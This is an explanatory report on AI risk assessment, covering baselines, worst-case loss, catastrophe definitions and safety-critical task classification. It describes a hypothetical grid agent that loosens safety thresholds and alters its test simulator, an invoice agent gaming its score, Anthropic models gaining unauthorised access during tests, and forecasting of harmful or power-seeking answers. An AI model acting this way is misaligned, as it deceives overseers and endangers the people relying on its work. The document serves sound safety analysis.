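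*Counterfactual harm* (2022) also defines harm formally, and its definition requires anyone judging whether an action was harmful to choose a default action to compare it with. The paper considers removing that choice by taking the largest harm over all possible defaults, but finds this undesirable in every example it explores. Taking the largest harm is equivalent to comparing each result with the best alternative, as C does.

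### Baselines that move

Developers of the most capable AI models use *marginal risk* to mean the difference between the risk with a new model and the risk at some baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, lists several baselines, including human performance, the models available in 2023 and the company's own previous model. It says the right choice may depend on the context or objective, and that marginal risk is generally easier to measure than total risk.

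To find the risk that language models add to a scenario, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates each of the scenario's parameters without them, relying heavily on historical frequencies, past cases and expert review. It notes that scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system have no such baseline. Without the system there is nothing to lose control of, so all of that risk counts as added.

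Present practice increasingly includes AI, so using it as the baseline can hide growth in total risk. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as 2023-level technology, with one that includes the most risk-enabling models already available. Its review of company policies found that developers don't consistently specify which they use. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that comparing each new model with existing ones could easily let total risk grow exponentially. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) compares this to the frog in slowly heating water.

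Suppose each new version of a system adds £100,000 a year to the expected loss, and the company approves any version whose expected loss is less than £150,000 a year above its predecessor's. After ten approvals in a row, the expected loss is £1 million a year higher than at the start, although each assessment showed an increase of only £100,000.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) says it is unclear whether the baseline should include other companies' systems, or even the systems they are expected to release. If the baseline included them, each company could act recklessly partly because it expected the others to. An assessor can avoid much of this problem by tying the baseline to a date, such as "present practice in January 2024", and continuing to use it as new models come out. The assessor can then report the change since that date alongside the change since the last version.

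### A definition of catastrophe

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) rejects both of the reference points that C uses. The paper concerns AI systems capable enough that people might lose control of them, and it aims to separate catastrophes from results that are merely disappointing. Distance from the best case can't do that, because a result far below the best may still leave everyone better off. For example, finding a £50 million drug when a £100 million one was available is a regret of £50 million, but it is still a large gain.

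They object to using the worst case because it represents an agent that knows what people want and sets out to do the opposite. The usual worry about AI is instead that a system will pursue some other goal and cause a catastrophe as a by-product. They compare this to people cutting down a rainforest, which is catastrophic for the animals but arguably much better for them than deliberate torture.

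This objection has less force for small tasks. A tired pharmacist can cause the worst outcome of a drug dose without malice, by misplacing a decimal point. The objection matters more for an agent with wide powers, because a malicious expert might use them to do far more harm than any likely accident would.

The paper uses value, which is loss with the sign reversed, so higher is better. An agent's *performance* is its expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. *Baseline value* is the expected total if nobody deploys the agent, and any performance below it is detrimental. Detrimental performance isn't always catastrophic, since a robot that knocks over a vase also falls below baseline. The paper therefore measures how bad performance is on a scale, with *orthogonal value* at the far end.

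Without the agent, the world would pass through a sequence of states that is closely connected to what people want. People have shaped the world to suit themselves and go on improving it, and they evolved to need things the Earth supplies, such as oxygen. Orthogonal value is the expected value of a sequence with no such connection. Formally, the sequence is random, independent of the designer's reward function, and drawn from the simplest probability distribution, meaning the one with the shortest computer program. With V^∅ for baseline value and V^⊥ for orthogonal value, performance V is *η-catastrophic* if

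$$V \le \eta V^{\perp} + (1-\eta)V^{\emptyset}$$

where η (eta) is between 0 and 1. At η = 1, performance must be as bad as orthogonal value or worse. At η = 0.5, it must have fallen at least halfway there from the baseline. The definition only makes sense if baseline value is the higher of the two, which the authors expect in realistic cases.

They calculate baseline value and orthogonal value for a toy world, a grid of 48 by 48 squares whose edges wrap round. Reward is high near one randomly placed square and low near another. Past human effort has left the starting position fairly close to the good square. Without the agent, the position has an 80% chance at each step of moving one square closer to it, and otherwise stays put. Each step's reward counts for 10% less than the one before. Staying at the starting position for ever would be worth about 4.1 on average, and continued improvement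 adds about 3.7, so baseline value is about 7.8. Orthogonal value is 0, because a sequence of positions that ignores the two special squares is as likely to be near one as the other. The threshold at η = 0.5 is halfway between the two values, at about 3.9.

The paper concedes that it isn't clear anyone would see a bad path through a grid as a catastrophe, so its example of one comes from Minecraft, a computer game in which players build with blocks. A human player has spent a long time building a city, and the designer may add an AI agent to help. The designer has in mind an ideal city and a most hated one, where every building looks like a giant spider.

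If the world has a billion cells and 440 types of block, a program can use just 12 symbols, excluding the code that all such programs share, to describe the distribution that makes every arrangement equally likely. An arrangement drawn from it would almost certainly contain no city, so everything the player had built would be gone. Another very short program fills the world with air. The paper argues that no program of 12 symbols or fewer could favour a good city, because describing the parks and buildings would take more symbols than that, as would describing spider buildings. Orthogonal value is therefore catastrophic for the designer but still far better than the worst case.

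This part of the argument is informal, and the authors say only that it seems very likely. The shortest program also depends on the programming language. Someone could construct a language in which the ideal city has the shortest description, and orthogonal value might then be excellent. The authors dismiss such languages as pathological and expect all common ones to agree. They prove a limit on how much simple distributions can concentrate on complex things, but the limit includes a constant that varies with the language, so the proof doesn't rule out the pathological languages.

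Both values also depend on a prior, a probability distribution over how the world works, its starting state and the reward function. The prior describes the designer's uncertainty, including uncertainty about preferences that the designer could write down given enough time but hasn't. It doesn't describe the agent's beliefs, because a designer may build those into the agent, which would make them part of what is being evaluated. Two designers with different priors can get different thresholds for the same agent.

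Assessors won't find the shortest program for a hospital, but they can use a rough substitute. Suppose an AI system maintains a hospital's patient records, with a baseline loss of £0. If the records became meaningless, restoring them and dealing with the resulting errors would cost £30 million. If somebody falsified them to injure as many patients as possible, the loss would be £500 million. Taking meaningless records as the orthogonal case gives a threshold of £15 million at η = 0.5, whereas C would be calculated from the £500 million loss.

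But performance is an average, so the definition can miss rare disasters. If the records system saves £100,000 in 999 years out of 1,000 and destroys the records in the remaining year, its expected gain is about £70,000 a year. That is better than the baseline, so its performance isn't catastrophic at any η. A worst-case measure would still include the lost records.

The paper also considers other points of comparison. Some researchers score an agent against one that acts at random. Random actions would hardly change the city in Minecraft but might wreck everything in other settings, so the comparison doesn't mean the same thing everywhere. The authors' first idea was a maximally competent agent with a goal unrelated to human preferences, which they used in an early version of *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), their paper on how capable agents cause catastrophes. They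 dropped it because the definition then depended on what such an agent would be likely to achieve, which isn't obvious.

### Regret as a fraction of criticality

Researchers sometimes divide regret by the distance between the best and worst cases. Marklund and colleagues cite Lukas Fluri and co-authors, who use this *normalised regret* in their 2025 paper on the perils of optimising learned reward functions. In the notation for losses it is

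$$\frac{L - L_{\text{opt}}}{L_{\text{worst}} - L_{\text{opt}}} = \frac{\text{regret}}{C}$$

The best outcome scores 0 and the worst scores 1. The units cancel, so pounds and pence give the same answer.

That is useful when the units mean nothing. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, study how to measure the difference between a reward function that an AI system has learnt and the true one. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the ranking of policies unchanged but makes every regret ten times as large. They therefore look for a distance *d* between reward functions that limits regret as a share of the range:

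$$\text{regret} \le U \times (\text{best} - \text{worst}) \times d$$

Here *U* is a fixed constant, and best and worst are the highest and lowest expected returns of any policy. The formula multiplies by the range because dividing by it would be undefined when all policies are equally good and the range is zero. Normalised regret is likewise undefined when C is zero.

Dividing by C gives a score that doesn't show how much is at stake. The table shows what a score of 0.5 means in three tasks and where present practice falls on the same scale.

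| Task | Regret at 0.5 | Loss at 0.5 | Score of present practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery routes | £2,000 | £12,000 | 0.125 |
| Drug dose | £1,000,000 | £1,000,000 | 0.000001 |
| Drug screening | £50,500,000 | −£49,500,000 | 0.99 |

A score of 0.5 for the drug dose is as bad as an even chance of killing the patient, but for drug screening it is a gain of £49.5 million, and any score below 0.99 is better than leaving the library alone. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* similarly recommends stating increases in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

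An exaggerated worst case also makes poor work look good. If an assessor raised the worst-case cost of the delivery routes from £14,000 to £140,000, the loss score for a plan that wasted £2,000 would drop from 0.5 to about 0.015, even though the plan would cost the same.

η has the same weakness, since it too is a fraction of a range. If the only thing an agent can undo is a shelf of vases, breaking them all might count as fully catastrophic. Anyone who reports a normalised figure should give the size of the range next to it.

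### Matching the reference point to the purpose

The right comparison depends on what somebody has to decide.

| Question | Compare with | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| How much can the quality of the work change the result? | Best outcome | C |
| How much harm could using the AI system do? | Present practice | L_worst − L_base |
| Is the AI system better on average? | Present practice | Expected loss − L_base |
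| Has risk grown over several versions? | Practice at a fixed date | Expected loss now − L_base at that date |
| How do methods compare across tasks with arbitrary units? | Best and worst outcomes | Normalised regret |
| Could a powerful agent undo what people have built? | Baseline and orthogonal values | η |

For safety decisions, L_worst − L_base is usually the figure to start from. This difference is almost £2,000,000 each for the drug dose and emergency braking, and £1,000,000 for drug screening. C is still useful in the laboratory. If the AI system might reject the one valuable compound, paying a chemist to recheck the compounds it rejects could be an excellent investment, and the company can justify it by the potential profit without calling the task dangerous.

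## Estimating and limiting the worst-case loss

C and L_worst − L_base both require the worst-case loss, which is usually the hardest of these figures to estimate. The worst outcome has often never happened, so someone has to work out what it would be.

### Three worst cases

Suppose the parcel company wants software to pay its suppliers' invoices. The company has £3 million in its current account and can borrow another £5 million on a credit line. If the software pays every genuine invoice once and on time, the loss is £0, so C equals L_worst. (All the figures for this example are invented.)

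The worst mistake in the company's records is a duplicate payment of £8,000 that it never recovered. L_worst is therefore at least £8,000, and may be higher.

The worst loss an accident could cause is much larger. A fault could make the software repeat a payment run until the account was empty, which would lose £3 million.

A capable system pursuing the wrong aim could do even more damage. Suppose the company scores an AI agent on how few invoices are outstanding. Without any wish to harm the company, the agent could get a perfect score by paying everything that looked like an invoice, including forgeries, and borrowing on the credit line when the account ran out. The company would lose £8 million. A fault is unlikely to cause this loss, because it takes several different steps in the right order.

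C is therefore £8,000, £3 million or £8 million, depending on what the assessor means by "worst". For an agent that can take all those steps, L_worst is £8 million. The accident figure is reasonable for software that can only repeat or garble payments. The company's records are useful mainly as a check that the other estimates aren't too low.

### Permissions, connections and ability

The table shows L_worst for the same task done by different systems, assuming that a clerk making the payments by hand would let through one wrong payment of up to £20,000 before noticing the problem.

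| System | What it can use | L_worst |
|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet that lists payments for a clerk | Nothing | £20,000 |
| Simple script | Current account | £3,000,000 |
| Simple script | Current account and credit line | £3,000,000 |
| Capable AI agent | Current account | £3,000,000 |
| Capable AI agent | Current account and credit line | £8,000,000 |

The script can't fill in a loan request, so its access to the credit line doesn't raise C. The extra £5 million is at risk only when a system has both permission to borrow and the ability to do it. If the company replaces the script with an agent and leaves the permissions unchanged, C rises from £3 million to £8 million and the old assessment is out of date. The drug dose has the same C whoever sets it, because setting a fatal dose takes no special permission or skill.

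A system can also be connected to more than anyone intended. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in 2026 that its models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during security tests, after a mistake left the test environments connected to the internet. Anthropic had found no sign of misbehaviour this severe in its audits before release.

### When harm takes skill

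*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (March 2026) sets out conditions under which a more capable agent does worse. In the paper, a designer can't write down everything people want, so the agent gets a proxy, a reward function that only approximates the true one. The proxy is *consequentialist*, meaning it depends only on outcomes and not on how the agent reached them, and it is fixed before the agent starts to learn. The agent then learns how its environment works and chooses the policy that earns the most proxy reward.

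The paper compares an agent that knows nothing about its environment or what people want with an agent that understands its environment thoroughly but has an arbitrary goal. The first behaves more or less at random. For example, a humanoid robot run by an untrained neural network would fall over and lie there. The second would rearrange the world to suit its goal, probably with catastrophic results. The paper puts its threshold for catastrophe somewhere between the values of these two kinds of behaviour.

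Its main example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Random actions would do little harm, because the agent would need considerable skill even to get a code change accepted. In the scenario, the utility company rewards a highly capable agent for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds to reduce shutdowns, then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. Its score is excellent, but the grid is now at serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.

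The company could forbid this particular trick once it knew about it, but the paper argues that there are too many such tricks to list in advance. Its first theorem gives a minimum for how much information about people's preferences the proxy must contain if the agent is to stay above the threshold:

$$\text{information} \ge \frac{1}{p} \times d$$

Each outcome has some chance of being one that a fully informed agent could bring about, and *p* is the highest of these chances. The agent may be unable to reach a given safe outcome, so the designer has to list several. If each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being reachable, the list needs about 1,000 of them. The other factor, *d*, measures how far the threshold is from the value of pursuing an arbitrary goal, and grows with the number of bits needed to specify a safe outcome.

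Suppose the threshold is 0.5 on a scale where 1 is the best possible value, the figure for an arbitrary goal is 0.000001, and *p* is one in a billion. Then *d* is about 9 bits, and the proxy needs about 9 billion bits, or just over a gigabyte. The paper's own illustration is far larger, supposing that one outcome might take terabytes to specify and that the designer might need millions or billions of outcomes. These figures are guesses, and they would make the requirement impossible to meet, whereas a gigabyte is an ordinary data set.

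The theorem also assumes that people's preferences are unrelated to what the agent can achieve, and that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. The second assumption is unrealistic, since someone who dislikes one blackout will dislike the rest. A further theorem allows the agent to generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, and the same formula holds, with *p* now the chance of reaching a group. According to the paper, this chance should be about as small as before, because outcomes similar to an unreachable one are usually unreachable too. That is plausible for narrow groups. But a capable agent could nearly always reach a group as broad as "the grid keeps running with its safety thresholds intact", and the amount of information required by the formula would then be very small.

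Random behaviour is safe only when harm is difficult to cause. A randomly chosen drug dose could easily kill a patient. For each severe outcome on the list, the assessor should work out whether causing it takes skill. If it does, as with the grid, L_worst rises with the system's ability. If it doesn't, a weak system can do as much harm as a strong one and is probably more likely to do it.

### Working forward from failures and back from harms

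Engineers often look for severe outcomes with *failure mode and effects analysis*. They list the parts of a system, the ways each part can fail, and what each failure would do to the whole. For drug dosing, the list might begin like this:

| Part | Failure | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Patient record | Weight in pounds entered as kilograms | Dose 2.2 times too high |
| Dosing software | Decimal point one place too far right | Dose 10 times too high |
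| Label printer | Previous patient's label printed again | Wrong drug |
| Infusion pump | Pump stops | Pain returns |

The team then rates how severe each effect is, and usually how likely it is and how easily staff would notice it. The most severe effect gives a first estimate of L_worst. The method covers single failures thoroughly but tends to miss harm that occurs only when several failures happen together.

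A *fault tree* starts from a harm and works back to its causes. The hospital writes "patient receives a fatal dose" at the top and the events that could cause it underneath, joined by "and" or "or". The patient receives a fatal dose if either the record *or* the software produces one *and* the pharmacist misses it. If the record and the software each produce a fatal dose once in 20,000 cases, one or the other does so about once in 10,000. If the pharmacist misses one in 100 of these, the patient receives a fatal dose once in a million cases, the same rate as for one pharmacist in the earlier comparison of dosing procedures.

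Adding another pharmacist who also misses one error in 100 would reduce this to once in 100 million only if the two pharmacists made their mistakes independently. In the earlier comparison, the figure for two pharmacists was higher, at once in 10 million. If both rely on the same wrong weight in the patient's record, the errors that get past one are more likely to get past the other.

A capable agent with the wrong aim can destroy that independence. In the energy grid example, the agent had a reason to cause both the loosened thresholds and the faulty simulator, so a fault tree that treated them as separate unlikely events and multiplied their probabilities would give far too low a figure. When estimating L_worst for such an agent, it is safer to assume that any safeguard the agent can alter will fail.

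### Knight Capital in 2012

On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital set out to fill 212 customer orders for shares. According to City AM's *Knight Capital fined $12m over trading mistake* (2013), Knight's software sent four million unintended orders in 45 minutes and traded more than 397 million shares. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reports that the firm lost more than $460 million and came close to bankruptcy.

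The fault was in an automated router, which sends orders to the market. Some of the day's orders qualified for a new programme at the New York Stock Exchange and triggered a coding defect that Knight already knew about. The router could then no longer detect when it had filled an order, according to UNSW's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule*.

If an assessor had judged the task by its 212 orders and decided that a mistake on any one of them could lose at most $10,000, they would have estimated L_worst at $2.12 million, less than 1/200 of what Knight lost. The assessor would have wrongly assumed that the size of a customer's order limited how much the router could trade. Knight had set capital thresholds for the whole firm, but its risk-monitoring tool had no link to order entry, so passing a threshold didn't stop the orders. According to Quimbee's case summary,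 *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, Knight kept sending orders while its technology staff looked for the problem.

A failure analysis of the router could have caught this. The list would naturally include "Router doesn't recognise a filled order", which makes the router keep trading until somebody stops it. The Associated Press' *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch* (2013) mentions emails that also gave Knight a chance to fix the error, although they weren't designed as alerts.

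Knight lost just over $10 million a minute. If the losses built up evenly, an automatic stop after one minute would have saved about $450 million. The firm's shares lost three-quarters of their value in two days, and it later merged with Getco, one of the firms that had rescued it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that Knight had inadequate safeguards on its access to the markets and hadn't properly reviewed the controls it did have. The commission announced a $12 million penalty, the first under its market access rule (SEC, 2013).

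### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

A language model's failures are harder to list than an order router's, because people can type anything into the model. Developers therefore test a sample of queries, but passing every test doesn't rule out rare failures. A model that fails on average once in 333 queries still has about a 5% chance of passing 1,000 tests in a row, and it would fail about 3,000 times over a million queries.

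A model's answers vary, so the same query might produce 9,999 refusals and one harmful answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a paper mainly by Anthropic researchers, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance of a harmful answer the query's *elicitation probability*. They estimate it by repeating the query many times, or calculate it from the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful text. These probabilities show which queries came closest to producing a harmful answer, even when every answer in a test was harmless.

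The highest elicitation probability rises as the number of queries, *n*, increases. Jones and colleagues found that the rise is fairly regular. If *p*(*n*) is the level that one query in *n* exceeds, then for large *n*

$$-\log p(n) \approx c\,n^{-k}$$

where *c* and *k* are positive constants that they estimate from the ten highest probabilities in the test. Suppose *p*(*n*) is 1 in 1,000,000 for 100 queries and 1 in 1,000 for 1,000 queries. The number of zeros has halved, and by this formula it halves again each time *n* grows tenfold. The forecast is therefore about 1 in 32 for 10,000 queries and 1 in 6 for 100,000.

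To test the method, they had an AI model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

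The average error was still a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. The true and forecast probabilities were mostly very small, so even these misses averaged less than 0.02 in absolute terms. But in a large deployment, it matters a great deal whether something happens once in a thousand queries or once in three million.

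A small risk per query can also become a large risk over many queries. If 100,000 queries each have a 1-in-50,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 86%. Jones and colleagues found that this combined risk could be high even when no single query was likely to produce a harmful answer. When they forecast this risk from 1,000 queries, they were off by a factor of about 20 on average, compared with about 300 for the simpler method.

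They also tried the method on behaviour nobody had asked for. They gave a model 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as to act as a sales or medical assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The average error in the forecast probability was 0.05, against 0.12 for the simpler method. The advantage was smaller, with errors of 0.14 and 0.18, when no instructions in the test sample had made the bad answer the more likely one. Developers most need a forecast in those cases. The researchers also caution that answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what a model does in open-ended work.

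The largest deployments in these experiments were at most about a thousand times the size of the test, but real ones can receive billions of queries. All the test queries also came from the same source as the queries used to check the forecasts. In practice, people who want harmful answers will change their approach when one fails, and new customers will use the model for new purposes.

A more basic problem is that the sample may contain no trace of the failure that matters. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) considers a rare kind of case that makes up a fraction ε of all cases. The chance that it is absent from *m* tests but appears at least once in *N* uses is

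$$(1-\varepsilon)^m\,[1-(1-\varepsilon)^N]$$

If a kind of case occurs once in 100,000 uses, there is a 99% chance that 1,000 tests will miss it and a million uses will include it. A curve fitted to the test results describes only the ordinary cases, so extending it won't reveal the rare ones.

Developers can search for rare failures, but finding an extreme one doesn't show how often it would occur in ordinary use. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes a method meant both to find such failures and to estimate their frequency. The paper applies it to 12 models, making them consume excessive computing resources and estimating how often they would do so on a reference set of prompts. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) start generating many answers and repeatedly shift effort to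 the unfinished ones that seem most likely to end in the rare failure. They report better estimates than plain repeated sampling gives.

All these methods estimate the probability of a behaviour that someone has already described. They can show that an outcome belongs on the assessor's list even though no test produced it, but they can't estimate the loss it would cause.

### Lowering the worst-case loss by design

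The invoice agent's L_worst of £8 million comes mostly from permissions that it rarely or never needs. Suppose the company normally pays out £40,000 a day. It asks the bank to block payments beyond £60,000 a day, including any made with borrowed money, and a clerk checks the account every evening. L_worst then falls to £60,000. If the clerk checks only once every five working days, L_worst is £300,000, because the agent could reach the limit every day until the next check.

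If genuine invoices exceed £60,000 on 12 days a year, and a manager's time and late fees cost £100 on each of those days, the limit costs the company £1,200 a year and removes £7.94 million from the worst case. The limit must apply to the total, since a cap of £10,000 on each payment would still let the agent lose £8 million in 800 payments. It must also be outside the agent's control and stop payments automatically; Knight's thresholds couldn't halt trading by themselves. One lesson the law firm WilmerHale draws from the case in *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* is that trading firms should have controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally.

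Making actions reversible lowers L_worst only if somebody is certain to notice a mistake in time to undo it. The company could hold every payment for 24 hours so that staff could cancel it, though it would lose any discounts for paying early. It could also keep backups of its accounts where the agent can't delete them. But some actions can't be undone, such as emailing customers' bank details to a stranger, so the company may prefer to have the agent draft emails and a person send them.

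In a staged release, the company first gives the agent access to only part of its money and credit. Suppose it has 20 depots, each with its own account holding an equal share, and starts with one depot. L_worst is then £400,000 during the trial. If the agent would save £10,000 a month across all the depots, a three-month trial at one of them gives up £28,500 of savings. The trial may reveal common faults while the possible loss is smaller. But if the depot makes 500 payments during the trial, a fault that occurs once in 100,000 payments has only a 0.5% chance of appearing. When the company extends the agent to every depot, L_worst returns to £8 million, however well the trial went, unless other limits are in place.

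A developer can also limit the agent's ability. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* considers an agent that earns proxy reward but is penalised for departing from harmless, uninformed behaviour. The paper proves that, however little information about people's preferences the designer can supply, some proxy and some strength of penalty make the agent do better on average than uninformed behaviour would. The only condition for this result, called Goldilocks' Law, is that some kinds of uninformed behaviour turn out better than others. The law does not guarantee that a developer can find a suitable penalty. Developers do something similar when they keep a model close to an earlier version during training, or stop training early.

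Limits on ability can reduce performance, because an agent that can't find a harmful strategy may also miss a brilliant one. The paper suggests updating the objective while the agent works, through feedback from the designer and questions from the agent, to reduce risk while giving up less performance. It leaves open when this would prevent a catastrophe.

### What limits cost when the AI's aim is unknown

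The company loses almost nothing by taking away the credit line, because paying invoices doesn't require it. The choice is harder when the AI could do harm with the same permission it needs for its work. Fudenberg and Liang model this case as a choice of which patients to treat. A treatment that helps is worth +1, one that fails is worth −1, and no treatment is worth 0. The AI can tell which patients will benefit, but the designer doesn't know whether it will use this knowledge to help patients or harm them.

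In their example, treatment would help 4/9 of patients, so out of 900 patients, 400 would benefit and 500 would not. The designer lets the AI choose 400 to treat. An AI that shares the designer's aim picks the 400 who would benefit and scores +400, while an AI with the opposite aim picks 400 of the others and scores −400. If the designer allows only 200 treatments, the scores are +200 and −200. Each point added to the best case lowers the worst case by a point, and changing the number of treatments can't improve that trade-off.

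This result appears in the abstract of the April 2026 version of Fudenberg and Liang. The June version omits it from the abstract but keeps it as a proposition. The practical lesson, given in the June version's conclusion, is that limiting how often an AI acts reduces exposure to the AI but doesn't make delegation safer per unit of benefit.

The possible loss equals the possible gain because a failed treatment does as much harm as a successful one does good. If a failure did ten times as much harm, the same 400 treatments would risk 4,000 points to gain 400.

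Limiting what the AI can learn about patients improves the trade-off between best-case gain and worst-case loss. Suppose the designer allows 150 treatments and gives the AI only information that can never identify a group of patients with less than a one-in-three chance of benefiting. In the best case, all 150 treatments succeed, for a score of +150. In the worst case, 50 patients still benefit and 100 do not, for a score of −50. The possible gain is now three times the possible loss.

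| Information given to the AI | Patients treated | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 400 | +400 | −400 |
| Unrestricted | 200 | +200 | −200 |
| Restricted | 150 | +150 | −50 |

To choose between the rows, Fudenberg and Liang weight the worst case at 5/8 and the best case at 3/8. The unrestricted AI with 400 treatments then scores −100, so the designer would do better to treat nobody. The restricted AI scores +25, the highest score available at those weights.

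How the designer restricts the AI's information depends on how often treatment works. In a group where treatment usually fails, the designer lets the AI have information that identifies patients who will certainly benefit, but only limited information about who will be harmed. Where treatment usually works, the designer reverses these limits. The designer can also use the model to decide which groups to use the AI for. In an example with three age groups, treatment helps 4/9 of patients aged 18 to 39, 7/10 of those aged 40 to 75 and 1/10 of those over 75. As the designer becomes more cautious, they stop using the AI for the oldest group first, then the middle one, and finally the youngest. The AI offers the most benefit for its risk when the success rate is close to one half, because the designer then has little idea whom to treat without it.

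In practice, the hard part would be finding information with the right limits. In the model, the designer can choose any limits, and Fudenberg and Liang leave deriving feasible ones from real data to later work. They also assume that the AI either fully shares or fully opposes the designer's aim, and that the designer chooses only once. An agent that merely wants few invoices outstanding falls between those extremes, and they don't yet know whether the equal exchange would hold for it.

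## Deciding whether a task is safety-critical or an optimisation task

Once assessors have estimated the worst-case loss, they can decide what standard the work has to meet. A task is *safety-critical* if at least one reachable outcome has a loss that the people responsible could not accept even once. It is an *optimisation task* if they can tolerate every reachable outcome and so aim for a low average loss. The hospital's task is safety-critical because a fatal dose is unacceptable however low the average loss is, whereas the parcel company can tolerate a few expensive days if its yearly costs are low.

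### Three tests

An assessor can classify most tasks by asking three questions in order:

1. Does any reachable outcome exceed the acceptable loss?
2. Does the loss jump as performance falls, or does it rise gradually?
3. Can somebody repair the damage before it spreads?

The people responsible have to set the acceptable loss, because the formula for C doesn't supply it. Suppose the parcel company could absorb a loss of £50,000 from one day's routes. The worst plan costs £14,000, so every outcome is tolerable. The hospital can't accept an avoidable death as an ordinary result of setting doses, so the loss from the worst dose is above its limit. It still has to tolerate a small chance of a fatal error, since no precaution can rule one out.

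A task can have a high C without being safety-critical. The drug screening has a C of £101 million, but its worst result is £1 million spent on useless compounds. If the company can afford that, screening is an optimisation task. A task can also change class when the agent's permissions change. If the parcel company could survive losing £500,000 but no more, paying invoices is safety-critical while the agent can lose £8 million. It becomes an optimisation task once the daily cap and evening check limit the loss to £60,000.

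How the loss rises determines how much warning people get. A slightly worse route plan adds a few miles and some late parcels, so the company notices its costs rising long before a day costs £14,000. People may get no such warning with a strong painkiller, because a dose that stops a patient's breathing can be only slightly higher than one that makes them drowsy.

Whether damage can be repaired depends on how quickly somebody notices it and how quickly it grows. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) includes detection time, recovery time and rollback success among its reliability measures. Average times can hide dangerous delays. If an antidote works only within an hour, and staff notice overdoses after 20 minutes on average but take more than an hour to notice one in 50, some patients will still die.

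| Question | Delivery routes | Drug dose |
|---|---|---|
| Does any outcome exceed the acceptable loss? | No | Yes, a death |
| How does the loss rise? | Gradually | Sharply above some dose |
| Can somebody repair the damage in time? | Usually, by replanning during the day | Only if staff notice within the hour |
| Class | Optimisation | Safety-critical |

If no outcome exceeds the acceptable loss, the task is an optimisation task, and the other answers only affect how often to check its costs. If any outcome does exceed it, the task is safety-critical unless somebody is certain to stop or repair the damage before the loss passes that limit. This is easier when the loss rises gradually. Suppose a refrigeration fault spoils £50,000 of vaccine an hour in a store holding £2 million worth. If an alarm sounds after the first hour, staff have 39 hours left to save the rest.

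Different groups accept very different losses. The Wright brothers, for example, accepted a much higher risk than airline passengers do now. Varshney and Alemzadeh say that road vehicles kill hundreds of thousands of people a year while commercial aircraft kill tens, and they take the difference as a sign of how subjective the public's acceptance of risk is. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) says that engineers, companies, regulators and the public have to work out a tolerable level of risk together, one that is neither so high that it harms safety nor so low that it harms innovation.

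### Varshney's Type A and Type B

Varshney's 2016 paper is one of the clearest early statements of the distinction. He counts an unwanted outcome as a harm only if its loss exceeds some threshold, so frequent minor annoyances aren't a safety problem. He defines safety as reducing both the risk of harm and the uncertainty about it. Risk is the expected loss from harm when the probabilities are known. *Epistemic uncertainty* is ignorance of the probabilities themselves, which more information could in principle reduce.

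His examples of Type A applications are medical diagnosis, loan approval and prison sentencing. Type B applications include choosing how much to compress a video stream every few seconds, picking the top story on a news site and recognising speech sounds. Average loss is a good enough target for Type B because no single error does much harm and developers can measure the average very precisely.

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of losing £100 on each case, so its expected loss is £1 per case. Over a million independent cases, the average loss will almost certainly be within 3p of £1. Over ten cases, the average will be either zero or at least £10. A hospital that uses a model on ten patients therefore can't count on getting the expected loss, even if it knows that figure exactly.

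The patients may differ from the people in the model's training data, and some kinds of patient may not appear there at all. For those patients, the model's answers depend on assumptions built into its design, which may be wrong.

Varshney's robust criterion deals with this by favouring the model whose maximum regret is smallest across all the conditions that might hold. In this invented example, a hospital doesn't know which ward will use its dosing model:

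| Expected loss per dose | Adult ward | Children's ward |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible model | £50 | £80 |
| Model 1 | £60 | £1,080 |
| Model 2 | £150 | £200 |

If 95% of the test cases are adults, Model 1 has the lower average loss, at £111 compared with £152.50 for Model 2. But Model 1 can be as much as £1,000 worse than the best model, compared with £120 for Model 2, so Model 2 is better by the robust criterion.

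Varshney's types combine severity with scale, and the two don't always go together. In their later paper, Varshney and Alemzadeh drop the labels and observe only that applications with higher losses tend to have more uncertainty. An AI model that answers medical questions for millions of people is an exception. Its developer can measure its average performance precisely, but a single answer could kill someone. So the assessor should classify a task by severity, and scale should affect only how well they can estimate the probabilities.

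People may judge the severity of the same harm differently, though. Varshney and Alemzadeh don't treat a biased job advert as a safety issue, because they regard the harm as delayed and hypothetical, but someone who repeatedly sees only adverts for badly paid jobs might disagree.

### Expected loss, tail loss and worst-case loss

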